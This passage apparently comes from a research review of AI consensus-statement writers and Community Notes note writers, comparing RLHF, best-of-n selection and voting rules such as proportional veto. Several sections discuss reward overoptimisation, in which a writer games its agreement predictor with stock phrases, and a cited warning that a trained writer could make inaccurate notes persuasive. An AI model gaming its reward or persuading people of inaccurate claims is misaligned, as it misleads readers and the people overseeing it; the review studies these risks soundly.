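Consensus writers do receive the group's opinions, so they can learn when to use the proposal. Suppose the opinions let the writer guess whether a group likes the proposal, and the guess is right with probability r. When the writer guesses that the group likes it, the proposal's expected gain is r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. This is greater than the phrase's gain of 0.3 only if r is above 65%. The table shows the ideal writer's behaviour at β = 0.1.

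| How often the guess is right | Statements with the proposal | Average gain in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 5% | 0.29 |
| 65% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 48% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.65 |

A writer that guesses right 80% of the time uses the proposal almost as often as best-of-n selection does, but sometimes gives it to the wrong group. If the writer guesses right less than 65% of the time, the phrase is the safer choice even when the opinions seem to favour the proposal.

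The predictor limits how much the writer can learn from the opinions. If it gives two groups the same scores, training won't teach the writer to treat them differently. This could happen with simulated respondents, which tend to miss differences between people with similar profiles.

A writer can also learn a procedure that works for every group but produces different details each time. For example, it could look for a figure that all members might accept, or add an exemption for a case that a dissenter mentioned. These procedures work for wages and taxes as well as roads, so training could reinforce them as consistently as a stock phrase. If looking for an acceptable figure raised the predicted score by 0.5 in every group, training would favor it over the stock phrase, and statements would become more specific.

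Whether this happens depends partly on what the writer can learn. A writer that could not match proposals to groups would settle on the phrase as β fell, much as Dymetman's limited writer settled on a few texts.

Researchers could check how much a trained writer relies on a group's opinions by swapping in those of another group discussing the same question. If people liked the statement written from the other group's opinions almost as much as the one written from their own, the writer would probably have learned to produce text that suits everyone. DeepMind's test with excluded members used a similar idea, but on a system that selected drafts.

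### Does training make different outputs more alike?

The example predicts that a writer that cannot tell groups apart will give them similar statements, while best-of-n selection will not. The nearest measured evidence comes from summaries of Reddit posts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of producing these summaries with LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

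- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the summaries in a dataset of about 120,000 posts.
- Best-of-16 selection used a reward model to choose among the fine-tuned model's summaries.
- Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to raise its score from the same reward model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

The reward model had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The researchers then had the models write sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured diversity within a prompt by comparing summaries of the same post, and diversity across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. They used three measures: the variety of word sequences, differences in meaning, and logical diversity, which is higher when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and lower when one implies another.

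| Summaries compared | Reinforcement learning vs supervised fine-tuning | Best-of-16 vs supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same post | Much less varied in wording and meaning | Not compared |
| Different posts | Slightly less varied in wording and meaning | Similar or more varied in wording and meaning |

Logical diversity showed no meaningful difference between the methods.

The results for different posts match the prediction. Both methods used the same reward model, but only reinforcement learning made the summaries more alike, so the reward model alone cannot explain this. The effect was small, but summaries of different posts have to differ in content. Consensus statements may have more room to become alike, since the same phrase about fairness can fit many questions.

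Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries with human-written ones, and best-of-16 selection did better than reinforcement learning, which had also made the summaries less diverse. Reinforcement learning did better when the models followed general instructions instead of summarising posts. Early tests on the instruction-following task found no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because the measures were designed for shorter texts.

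Kirk and colleagues' results support only one step of the argument, that a trained writer can produce more uniform text than selection does. They don't show whether the text is also more general, because the study did not measure how much the summaries ruled out. Uniform text can still be specific, as when a writer gives every town the same detailed plan for 20 mph zones. A writer could also produce varied but general text by giving each town a new platitude.

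Loss of diversity among drafts for the same prompt would matter most if a designer wanted to combine reinforcement learning with selection. If a trained writer produced sixteen almost identical drafts for a group, selecting the best would achieve little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be preferable when a system will choose among many outputs. For a similar reason, Bakker and colleagues ignored agreement ratings when they fine-tuned their consensus writer.

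### Later evidence on where diversity disappears

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning is often not the main cause of lost diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models with copies released from each stage of training. They tested thirteen 7-billion-parameter models on fifteen tasks and measured how much the outputs varied in meaning.

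The "Think" models learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The "Instruct" models learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), followed by reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

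| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity, especially when the examples came from only two models. A narrow set of example statements could therefore reduce the range of a consensus writer's proposals before any training on predicted agreement. The Think models lost 78% of their diversity on PRISM, one test of whether models impose a single perspective on contested topics.

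The results do not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost diversity in a consensus system. The study rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas a consensus system would reward answers that a model predicts people will approve of. RL-Zero's average also includes tasks that its training did not target. On story writing, it kept about all of the base model's diversity, but judges preferred its stories only about half the time, so training had probably changed little.

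Reinforcement learning reduced diversity sharply when one approach worked for most problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost a further 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. A consensus writer could lose diversity in a similar way if one phrase raised the predicted score in every group.

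The loss was also easy to overlook because the trained models often expressed the same content in different words. A designer who checked only for repeated wording could miss that a consensus writer had produced twenty statements that all called for safer roads.

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because a good writer should stop making mistakes. To exclude this kind of loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the overall loss remained among correct answers, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. A similar analysis of consensus statements could first remove drafts that misrepresent people's opinions, then count the different compromises among the rest.

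Using a larger model as the writer would not necessarily make its statements more varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Models trained to follow instructions wrote much less varied stories than their base models, and in most comparisons the larger ones wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

### Can a KL penalty preserve variety?

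The evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty, which keeps the writer close to the base model, preserves variety. According to the theory in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity keeps falling during training without the penalty. Adding it preserves some diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. However, when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty in their summarisation experiment, both performance and the diversity of summaries for the same prompt fell. Designers therefore need to measure the penalty's effect on their own writer.

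*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the goal of training instead of relying on a penalty. The method divides each output's reward by the probability of producing that output, so that outputs appear in proportion to their rewards.

This would preserve variety but wouldn't make the writer better at matching proposals to groups. Suppose a statement with the phrase gets an average predicted score of 4.3 and one with the 20 mph proposal gets 4.0. A writer that ignores the opinions would then use the phrase 52% of the time and the proposal 48%. The statements would be more specific overall than at β = 0.1, but half of the proposals would still go to groups that dislike them.

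### Simple features come first

A stock phrase is probably easier to learn than a rule for predicting which groups would like a 20 mph limit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that limited models relied more on a simple feature, the length of the text. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty. They used DPO and two similar methods, which don't need a separate reward model.

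Rafailov and colleagues compared each summary's probability under the trained writer with its probability before training. They calculated how much of the variation in this change the summary's length explained. Length explained more of the variation for smaller writers, and for writers of every size when the penalty kept them closer to the starting model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features.

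A tight KL budget allows only a small total change, so a feature can explain a larger share of that change and still have a smaller effect. Half of a small change can be less than a fifth of a large one. Length is also not the same as generality, so the result is relevant only as a sign that limited writers may learn easy features before harder ones.

The exponential formula alone does not predict this preference for simple features. An ideal writer that can tell perfectly which groups like the proposal would use it for 67% of those groups and 21% of the others, even at β = 1, where the penalty allows only small changes. If a real writer instead overused the phrase at this stage, it would probably be because the phrase was easier to learn.

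More search could then make statements more specific. Early in training, the writer might add the phrase everywhere because it hadn't learned when the proposal would work. Later, it might learn which groups to offer the proposal to. An experiment that measured generality only early in training would find a drift towards platitudes that further training might reverse.

However, further training can also make a writer worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that writers with looser KL budgets often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then declined. Correcting for length did not prevent this decline and may have worsened it. Similarly, if a designer penalised one stock phrase, the writer might learn another or start to exploit a different error in the predictor.

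### Training note writers on community ratings

No published system from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a consensus writer by reinforcement learning with a group's predicted agreement as the reward. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) trains one by reinforcement learning, but rewards it for following a format, resembling a reference statement and matching the majority's position. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) searches for a good statement as the model writes, without training the model.

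Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, make the closest proposal in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They suggest that both language models and people should write notes, but only people should decide which ones to show. They call their training method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note. The system would combine these predictions using the Community Notes rule, as Supernotes does, but use the result as the reward for training the writer. This is very similar to training a consensus writer on predicted agreement, except that raters judge whether a note is helpful.

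Li and colleagues expect that simply maximising the reward would lead the writer to a "safe, bland optimum". Notes could converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style, crowding out more expressive or nuanced writing. They also warn that a writer might learn to make inaccurate notes persuasive, that human writers might lose interest, and that the number of notes could overwhelm the raters.

To avoid blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that use a new style, a different framing or other lines of research. Only some of these rewards would counter a drift towards generality. A note that reports newly found evidence may rule out more possibilities, but a new style can leave a statement just as general. For example, "Let every street be kind to every traveller" is a more novel way of saying that roads should be safe, but it is no more specific.

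The proposal reports no experiments. Later studies test other ways of writing notes with language models, and none isolates the effect of the proposed training. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an automated note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written ones. The writer followed a series of prompts and searches, and the paper does not mention training it on ratings. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated its notes helpful more often than the human-written ones. They also tended to find its language more neutral and its sources better.

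The automated notes had their largest advantage, about ten percentage points, among moderate raters. If they had succeeded mainly by leaving out whatever might annoy partisans, one would expect the advantage to be largest among partisans. This is weak evidence against the idea that blandness explains their success, and we can infer little from it about what a writer would do after thousands of rounds of training on the same ratings.

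In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and written suggestions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X's Keith Coleman describing this as "continuous learning from community feedback". But revising a note doesn't in itself change the model that wrote it.

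De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Helpfulness rose most after revisions that used a suggestion challenging the note's main claim. Reinforcement learning on ratings alone would discard such suggestions, so a writer trained this way may learn specific corrections less easily than a generally acceptable tone.

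X's Community Writer is the closest system in use to the proposal. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs it, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data, including which notes people had found helpful. The researchers do not name the training method, so it may not have been reinforcement learning.

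The Community Writer also selects among drafts. CN Grok writes up to three notes on a post, and a separate model picks the one it predicts is most likely to be rated helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Other models then reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed. The system submitted notes on only about 12–30% of the posts it had drafted notes for, depending on how strongly users had signalled that a post needed one.

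In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters judged helpful enough to show. These figures do not isolate the contribution of CN Grok's training, because the system also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes with poor early ratings. Miller and colleagues do not report how specific the notes were.

The data for a better test may already exist. The second writing model, Grok 4.20, works from a detailed prompt without CN Grok's special training. When both models produced an acceptable note, the system normally submitted only CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could submit both. Human coders could compare these pairs without knowing which model wrote each note, and score how much each note rules out. Their prompts also differ, so for a cleaner comparison the company would need to give both models the same prompt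 and score their drafts before any filtering.

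## Changing the aggregation rule: averages, worst-off members, vetoes and several statements

In the worked calculation, under heavy search, 29% of the chosen statements were general when three of the five residents had to accept, and 71% were when all five did. If that pattern is typical, rules that give dissenters more power should produce more general statements. DeepMind's 2022 experiment could not test this, because switching between welfare functions made no clear difference to people's ratings. Two later studies change the rule more radically: one builds the statement piece by piece for whoever likes it least, and the other lets minorities block drafts.

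### Writing for the worst-off member

Best-of-n selection applies its rule to finished drafts. Blair and Larson, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply an egalitarian rule while the system is still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each member of the group, the system prompts a model with that person's opinion and records the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The person's score for a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The system then searches for the statement whose lowest score from any member is highest.

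The published version of the paper (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for two people, one who favours solar energy and one who favours nuclear. Each statement begins with "We should".

| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
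| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio wins under the egalitarian rule, and the evasive "wait and see" comes last. The portfolio is more general than either of the specific energy plans, but the egalitarian rule doesn't explain why a more general statement won here, because both people score the portfolio above everything else and it would also win on the average.

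A complete search is impossible for real statements. Even with two choices for each token, a statement of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ versions. Blair and Larson therefore use two shortcuts. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial statements, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the best. Finite lookahead tries every continuation a few tokens long, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.

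Blair and Larson suggest that looking ahead can reduce hedging. A system that judges only the next token may choose an uninformative one because somebody objects to every informative one. Suppose the statement so far is "The speed limit should be". A driver's model gives "reasonable" a probability of 0.4 and "20 mph" 0.3, while a cyclist's gives them 0.4 and 0.7. If the system compares the lowest probabilities one step at a time, it chooses "reasonable", by 0.4 to 0.3. Now suppose that both models give "outside the school" a probability of 0.9 after "20 mph", and "for everyone" 0.5 after "reasonable". Over two steps, the lowest probabilities are 0.27 for "20 mph outside the school" and 0.20 for "reasonable for everyone". Looking ahead makes this statement more specific because the system takes into account the qualification that makes the figure acceptable. Blair and Larson did not test whether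 this happens in practice.

### More search, with mixed results

The first test used three questions and the participants' opinions from the Habermas Machine data. The 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 wrote the statements and supplied the scores. A second test used five questions, with Gemma 2 writing the statements. The table reports perplexity for the worst-off member, which is low when that person's model assigns high probability to the statement's tokens. For the last column, GPT-4.1 ranked the outputs of six methods on behalf of each member, and the figure is the worst rank it assigned for any member. Lower is better throughout.

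| Method | First test, scored by Llama | Second test, scored by Gemma | Second test, scored by Llama | Second test, worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, four partial statements | 2.9 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Best of four drafts (five in the second test) | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Best of 50 drafts | – | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Habermas Machine, run on an ordinary language model | 9.7 | 17.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

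Beam search clearly won the first test, but the competing method chose from only four drafts, and the model that guided the search also scored the result. In the second test, the best of 50 drafts beat beam search on all three measures. When Llama scored Gemma's statements, beam search did worse than even the best of five. The original Habermas Machine's statements had the highest perplexity in the first test (15.7). Blair and Larson suggest this may be because a different model wrote them, so the figure is weak evidence of how fair they were.

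The second test also varied the number of drafts, which few experiments with consensus statements have done.

| Drafts | Perplexity according to Gemma | Perplexity according to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Gemma's score kept improving up to twenty drafts, while Llama's had nearly stopped improving at five. This resembles the start of overoptimisation, although Llama's score is only another prediction and the results varied a lot between questions. Increasing the Habermas Machine's candidates from 1 to 50 brought no clear improvement, but it selected them by simulated votes, not perplexity. Beam search became worse on every measure when it kept eight partial statements instead of four. Blair and Larson attribute this to discarding partial statements too early. Even Gemma's own score got worse, so the wider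 search had failed to optimise its target rather than optimised it too much.

Nobody scored the statements for specificity. The code is public, so researchers could regenerate the best-of-n series and have human coders rate each statement's specificity. This would test directly whether the statements drift towards generality.

### Does a likely statement have a person's agreement?

Blair and Larson tested their score on 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The scores matched the ratings better when the model received more of a person's opinion, but the correlation was still fairly low with the full text. The score uses the probability that someone would write a sentence, which is different from their willingness to sign it.

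Likelihood may also favour general wording for reasons unrelated to agreement. A language model must divide its probability among everything it might write next. Suppose a resident would be equally happy with a limit of 20, 25 or 30 mph. The model can give each figure a third of the probability at most, so each gets a low score even though the resident would accept all three. A stock phrase can score higher because most people word it the same way. An endorsement predictor trained on ratings would avoid the problem, because it could give all three figures a high score.

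### Reading the sample statements

The paper prints one statement from each method for the three questions in the first test. The five participants were divided on whether we live in a golden age of democracy. The Habermas Machine run on an ordinary language model produced a statement that called the concept "complex and contentious", listed challenges and committed to reform. Lookahead's statement used a similar phrase, "complex and multifaceted". Beam search, which had the best predicted score, answered with a plain no, although two participants had said yes.

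The order is nearly reversed on using animals for food. Beam search produced a statement that this is "generally acceptable" if people treat the animals with respect and care, while the prompted Habermas Machine produced a call for a ban on inhumane farming practices, which rules out more. Nearly everyone wanted closer ties between Britain and Europe, and all the methods produced statements in favour of them. The beam search statement went as far as recommending membership of the European Union "or a similar entity".

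In a fourth example, 41 participants discussed how to improve Bowling Green and the surrounding county. The better-scoring statements were less specific. The beam search statement (perplexity 3.3) listed problems such as housing, public transport and mental health without proposing much, while the prompted Habermas Machine's statement (14.1) mentioned traffic cameras, tenants' rights and the enforcement of parking rules. The Habermas Machine's developers would expect this of large groups, but the example is only one run on one question.

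These samples are only illustrative, because there is one statement per method and question, and the methods differ in their prompts as well as their search. But they show that optimising for the worst-off member can produce a statement that directly contradicts some members' views, at least when the score is as weakly related to agreement as this one.

### Choosing by lottery

Blair and Larson also consider a system that draws its statement at random. It sets the probability of each possible statement to maximize the product of people's individual expected scores, called Nash welfare.

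In the energy example, the lottery would always choose the diverse portfolio. If the writer had produced only the solar and nuclear plans, the best lottery would choose solar 31% of the time and nuclear 69%. The solar supporter's expected score would be 0.289.

Such a lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no group of people could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and using it as it pleased. The solar supporter is half of the group, and putting half of the probability on solar would give them 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, less than the lottery's 0.289. A system that maximised the average would always choose nuclear and leave them with 0.20, so they would have reason to object.

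A lottery can therefore be fair without producing anything general, because each draw may be a specific plan that only some people want, which also makes it an odd way to write a joint statement. Blair and Larson checked the core property only on an artificial set of 81 short sequences with randomly generated preferences. To use the method on real text, a designer would have to cut the possibilities down to a manageable number. Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the cut removes a statement that everyone values. The cut could easily remove a specific compromise that the writer rarely produces.

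### A veto in proportion to a group's size

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, is a poor way to find common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the drafts that no coalition can block. A coalition can block a draft if all its members prefer the same large set of other drafts to it, and larger coalitions need smaller sets. A coalition of 30% of participants needs to agree on more than 70% of the pool, and a coalition of 60% on more than 40%.

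Take three drivers and two cyclists who rank four drafts, each making up a quarter of the pool.

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drivers | Remove all 20 mph zones | 20 mph outside the school | Roads should be safe | 20 mph everywhere |
| Two cyclists | 20 mph everywhere | 20 mph outside the school | Roads should be safe | Remove all 20 mph zones |

Under the Schulze method, the draft to remove the zones wins because it beats every other draft by 3 votes to 2. But the two cyclists are 40% of the group and both prefer the other three drafts, which make up 75% of the pool, so they can block it. The drivers can block 20 mph everywhere in the same way. A coalition of all five needs only one draft that everyone prefers. Everyone prefers the school limit to the safe-roads draft, so the safe-roads draft is blocked too, which leaves only the school limit.

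Chooi and colleagues measure how far a draft is from the core by its critical ε. A coalition's score is its share of the people plus the share of the pool that all its members prefer to the draft, minus 1. The critical ε is the highest score of any coalition, or zero if none is positive. It is 0.15 for removing the zones (0.4 + 0.75 − 1), 0.35 for 20 mph everywhere, 0.25 for the safe-roads draft and 0 for the school limit. By this measure, the safe-roads platitude is worse common ground than removing the zones, the majority's favourite.

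The result depends on the rankings. If all five residents ranked the safe-roads platitude second and the school limit third, only the platitude would be in the core.

The core cannot be empty when the pool is finite. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, recount Moulin's proof of this and note that with two voters, the core contains the drafts that both rank in their top half, except any that both rank below the same other draft.

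*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows why the members of a coalition must all prefer the same drafts to the one they block. In its example, two voters rank three options in opposite orders. The options might be speed limits of 20, 25 and 30 mph. Each voter can block their last choice. If two voters could block an option whenever each preferred some other option, they could also block 25, since one prefers 20 and the other 30, and nothing would be left. Because no option is preferred to 25 by both voters, 25 survives. The condition protects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, and in this case the compromise is a specific speed limit.

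### How different ways of choosing scored

In Chooi and colleagues' own procedure, the system draws several drafts and a randomly chosen person strikes out the one they like least. New randomly chosen people repeat this step until one draft remains. If everyone ranked the drafts identically, the remaining draft would be everyone's favourite, so the procedure differs from best-of-n selection only when people disagree.

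The number of drafts this needs doesn't depend on population size, but it rises steeply with the precision required. About 30 drafts are enough to be 95% sure of including one with a critical ε of 0.1 or less, but their formula requires about 10,800 to guarantee with the same confidence that the procedure picks such a draft. They prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. DeepMind's sixteen drafts are far too few for such a guarantee, although a small sample may do well in ordinary cases.

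It did so in their simulations. A language model played 100 people with different profiles, wrote one statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each method then used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, except where the table indicates otherwise. The table shows the average critical ε of the chosen statement among all 100 people, in percentage points, for three of the six topics.

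| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Borda count (points for each statement ranked lower) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.65 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| Language model picks from the 20 statements | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Language model picks from all 100 statements | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
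| Language model writes a new statement from the topic alone | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random choice | 6.09 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

The veto procedure in these tests was a close variant of the one described above. Schulze's average critical ε was about ten times the veto procedure's on most topics. The absolute difference is small, because even a random statement was only about one point from the core on five of the six topics. Schulze's failures were rare but could be large, with a critical ε of around 14 points in its worst trials on abortion. Plurality did worse than random choice on every topic, presumably because it favors statements that one faction loves.

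Language models chose fairly well when they saw only the statements, but showing them the voters' rankings too often made their choices worse. On abortion, for example, the average for a model choosing among 20 statements rose from 0.38 to 1.43 points.

On abortion, a model given no information about the voters wrote a statement about as close to the core as Schulze's winner, though it did worse than Schulze on the other five topics. A generic statement can therefore be mistaken for common ground. But when the researchers used only conservative voters, the model's average distance from the core on abortion rose to 27.8 points, compared with 17.5 for a random statement and 0.13 for the veto procedure. The model's text suited a mixed population, and a more uniform group would have had good reason to reject it. Text written without any group's input isn't equally acceptable to every group, however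 moderate it sounds.

All the voters were simulated, so the rankings probably contain the same kinds of errors seen with other simulated respondents. Chooi and colleagues did not measure how specific the winning statements were.

### Why the pool of drafts matters

The Schulze method ignores extra copies of a draft, but the proportional veto core deliberately counts them. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a writer that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze selects it, while the veto lets even a small minority block it because its members prefer the other 99 statements.

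The same feature can work against specific statements. Suppose that 25% of residents dislike the 20 mph draft and prefer every general draft to it. If 80% of the pool is general, they can block the 20 mph draft, because blocking it takes more than 20% of the population. If only 20% of the pool is general, and there is no other draft they all prefer to the 20 mph one, blocking it takes more than 80%, so they can't. The outcome depends on the share of general drafts in the pool, even though residents' opinions are the same in both cases.

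General drafts are hard to block when they dominate the pool. If only 20% of the pool is specific, residents who prefer every specific draft to a platitude can block the platitude only if they make up more than 80% of the population. A writer that already leans towards platitudes therefore makes it harder for specific drafts to pass the veto. If a designer first trained the writer on predicted agreement and then added a veto to protect minorities, the veto could reinforce any drift the training had caused.

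Chooi and colleagues recognise that the pool of statements has to be broadly acceptable, and they consider how to choose it. In their main experiment, each simulated person wrote one statement, so the pool reflected the population. However, the prompt asked them all for a "bridging statement" that looks for common ground. There were probably few blunt proposals for the voters to block, which may also explain why random choice did so well. A pool in which people simply said what they wanted would be a harder test and would probably contain more specific statements.

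### Do stronger minority rights mean more general statements?

The expectation holds best for rules that need everyone's assent, because one person's objection to one detail is enough to reject a draft. A proportional veto gives each person much less power to block drafts. In the worked calculation, each of the five residents rejects about 39% of the drafts. Under unanimity, each resident can block all the drafts they reject, but under the proportional veto, a resident acting alone can block only those in the bottom fifth of their own ranking. If that fifth is a random selection of the drafts they reject, 40% of the drafts that no single resident can block are general, compared with 20% for the base model and 71% under unanimity.

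Coalitions can block more drafts, and here the two kinds of rule can have opposite effects. Suppose everybody accepts both the safe-roads draft and the school limit but prefers the school limit. In the pass/fail model, both drafts pass, and the system chooses between them at random. Under the veto rule, the whole group can block the safe-roads draft because they all prefer the school limit. A rule based on rankings can thus remove a platitude that everybody finds acceptable, provided the pool contains a specific draft that everybody likes better.

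The egalitarian rule lies in between. It doesn't require every member to accept the statement, but the outcome depends entirely on the least satisfied member. This will often be someone who objects to a detail, but it could also be a parent who has campaigned for years for a crossing and rates "Roads should be safe" 2 out of 7 because it commits the council to nothing. The rule would then favour a specific draft that this parent rates 4, as long as everyone else rates it above 2.

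So giving minorities more power makes statements more general only when detail is what minorities dislike most. No study has measured how often this is the case. Chooi and colleagues have published their code, and a first test would be to score their 100 statements per topic for specificity and compare the winning statements under each rule.

### Several statements in place of one

Another way to protect minorities is to choose several statements instead of one. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to produce a slate of statements, which may contradict each other. Each person counts as represented by one of these statements, not by their average agreement with the whole slate.

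Their fairness condition is called balanced justified representation. For a slate of k statements, it must be possible to assign each statement an equal share of the people without leaving out any group large enough to deserve a statement. Suppose ten residents get two statements, each representing five of them. The slate fails if five residents would all rate some statement at least 6 but each rate their assigned statement below 6. If six residents want 20 mph and four want 30, one of the six has to be assigned to the 30 mph statement. The condition allows this because one person in ten is too small a group to claim half of the slate.

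In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the method produced five statements meant to represent the views of the US population on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the text must go to the majority's view. Two statements of equal length would satisfy a weaker condition, but they would make opinion look evenly divided.

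The system first asks the language model for a statement that as many people as possible would give the highest rating. If the statement has enough supporters for its length, the system adds it, removes the people it represents, and continues with the rest. With 100 words for ten residents, a statement of 20 words needs two supporters and one of 50 words needs five. The system accepts lower ratings only when it finds no statement with enough supporters at the current level. It can therefore add a platitude that everybody mildly approves of only after it has looked for statements that some people strongly support. On four datasets of drug reviews and proposals for a city, the system did better than four simpler methods in satisfaction and proportionality.

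The worked calculation suggests how much content this could preserve. If a statement needs only two of the five residents to accept it, 87% of specific drafts and nearly all general ones pass. Under heavy search, the general share is then 22%, barely above the base model's 20%. This is only a calculation, because neither group of researchers compared the specificity of their slates with a single consensus statement. Boehmer and colleagues' rule also counts length against a statement, so a long plan needs more supporters than a slogan does.

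The residents lose a joint position. A slate that contains both "The limit should be 20" and "The limit should be 30" shows the council how opinion is divided, but not which limit to put on the signs. It may also leave out a limit of 25 that both sides could have accepted, since each side is better represented by its own figure. A resident counts as represented even if they detest every other statement on the slate. These drawbacks may be acceptable if the town wants to know what its people think, but if it has to set one limit, someone still has to find the compromise or take a vote.
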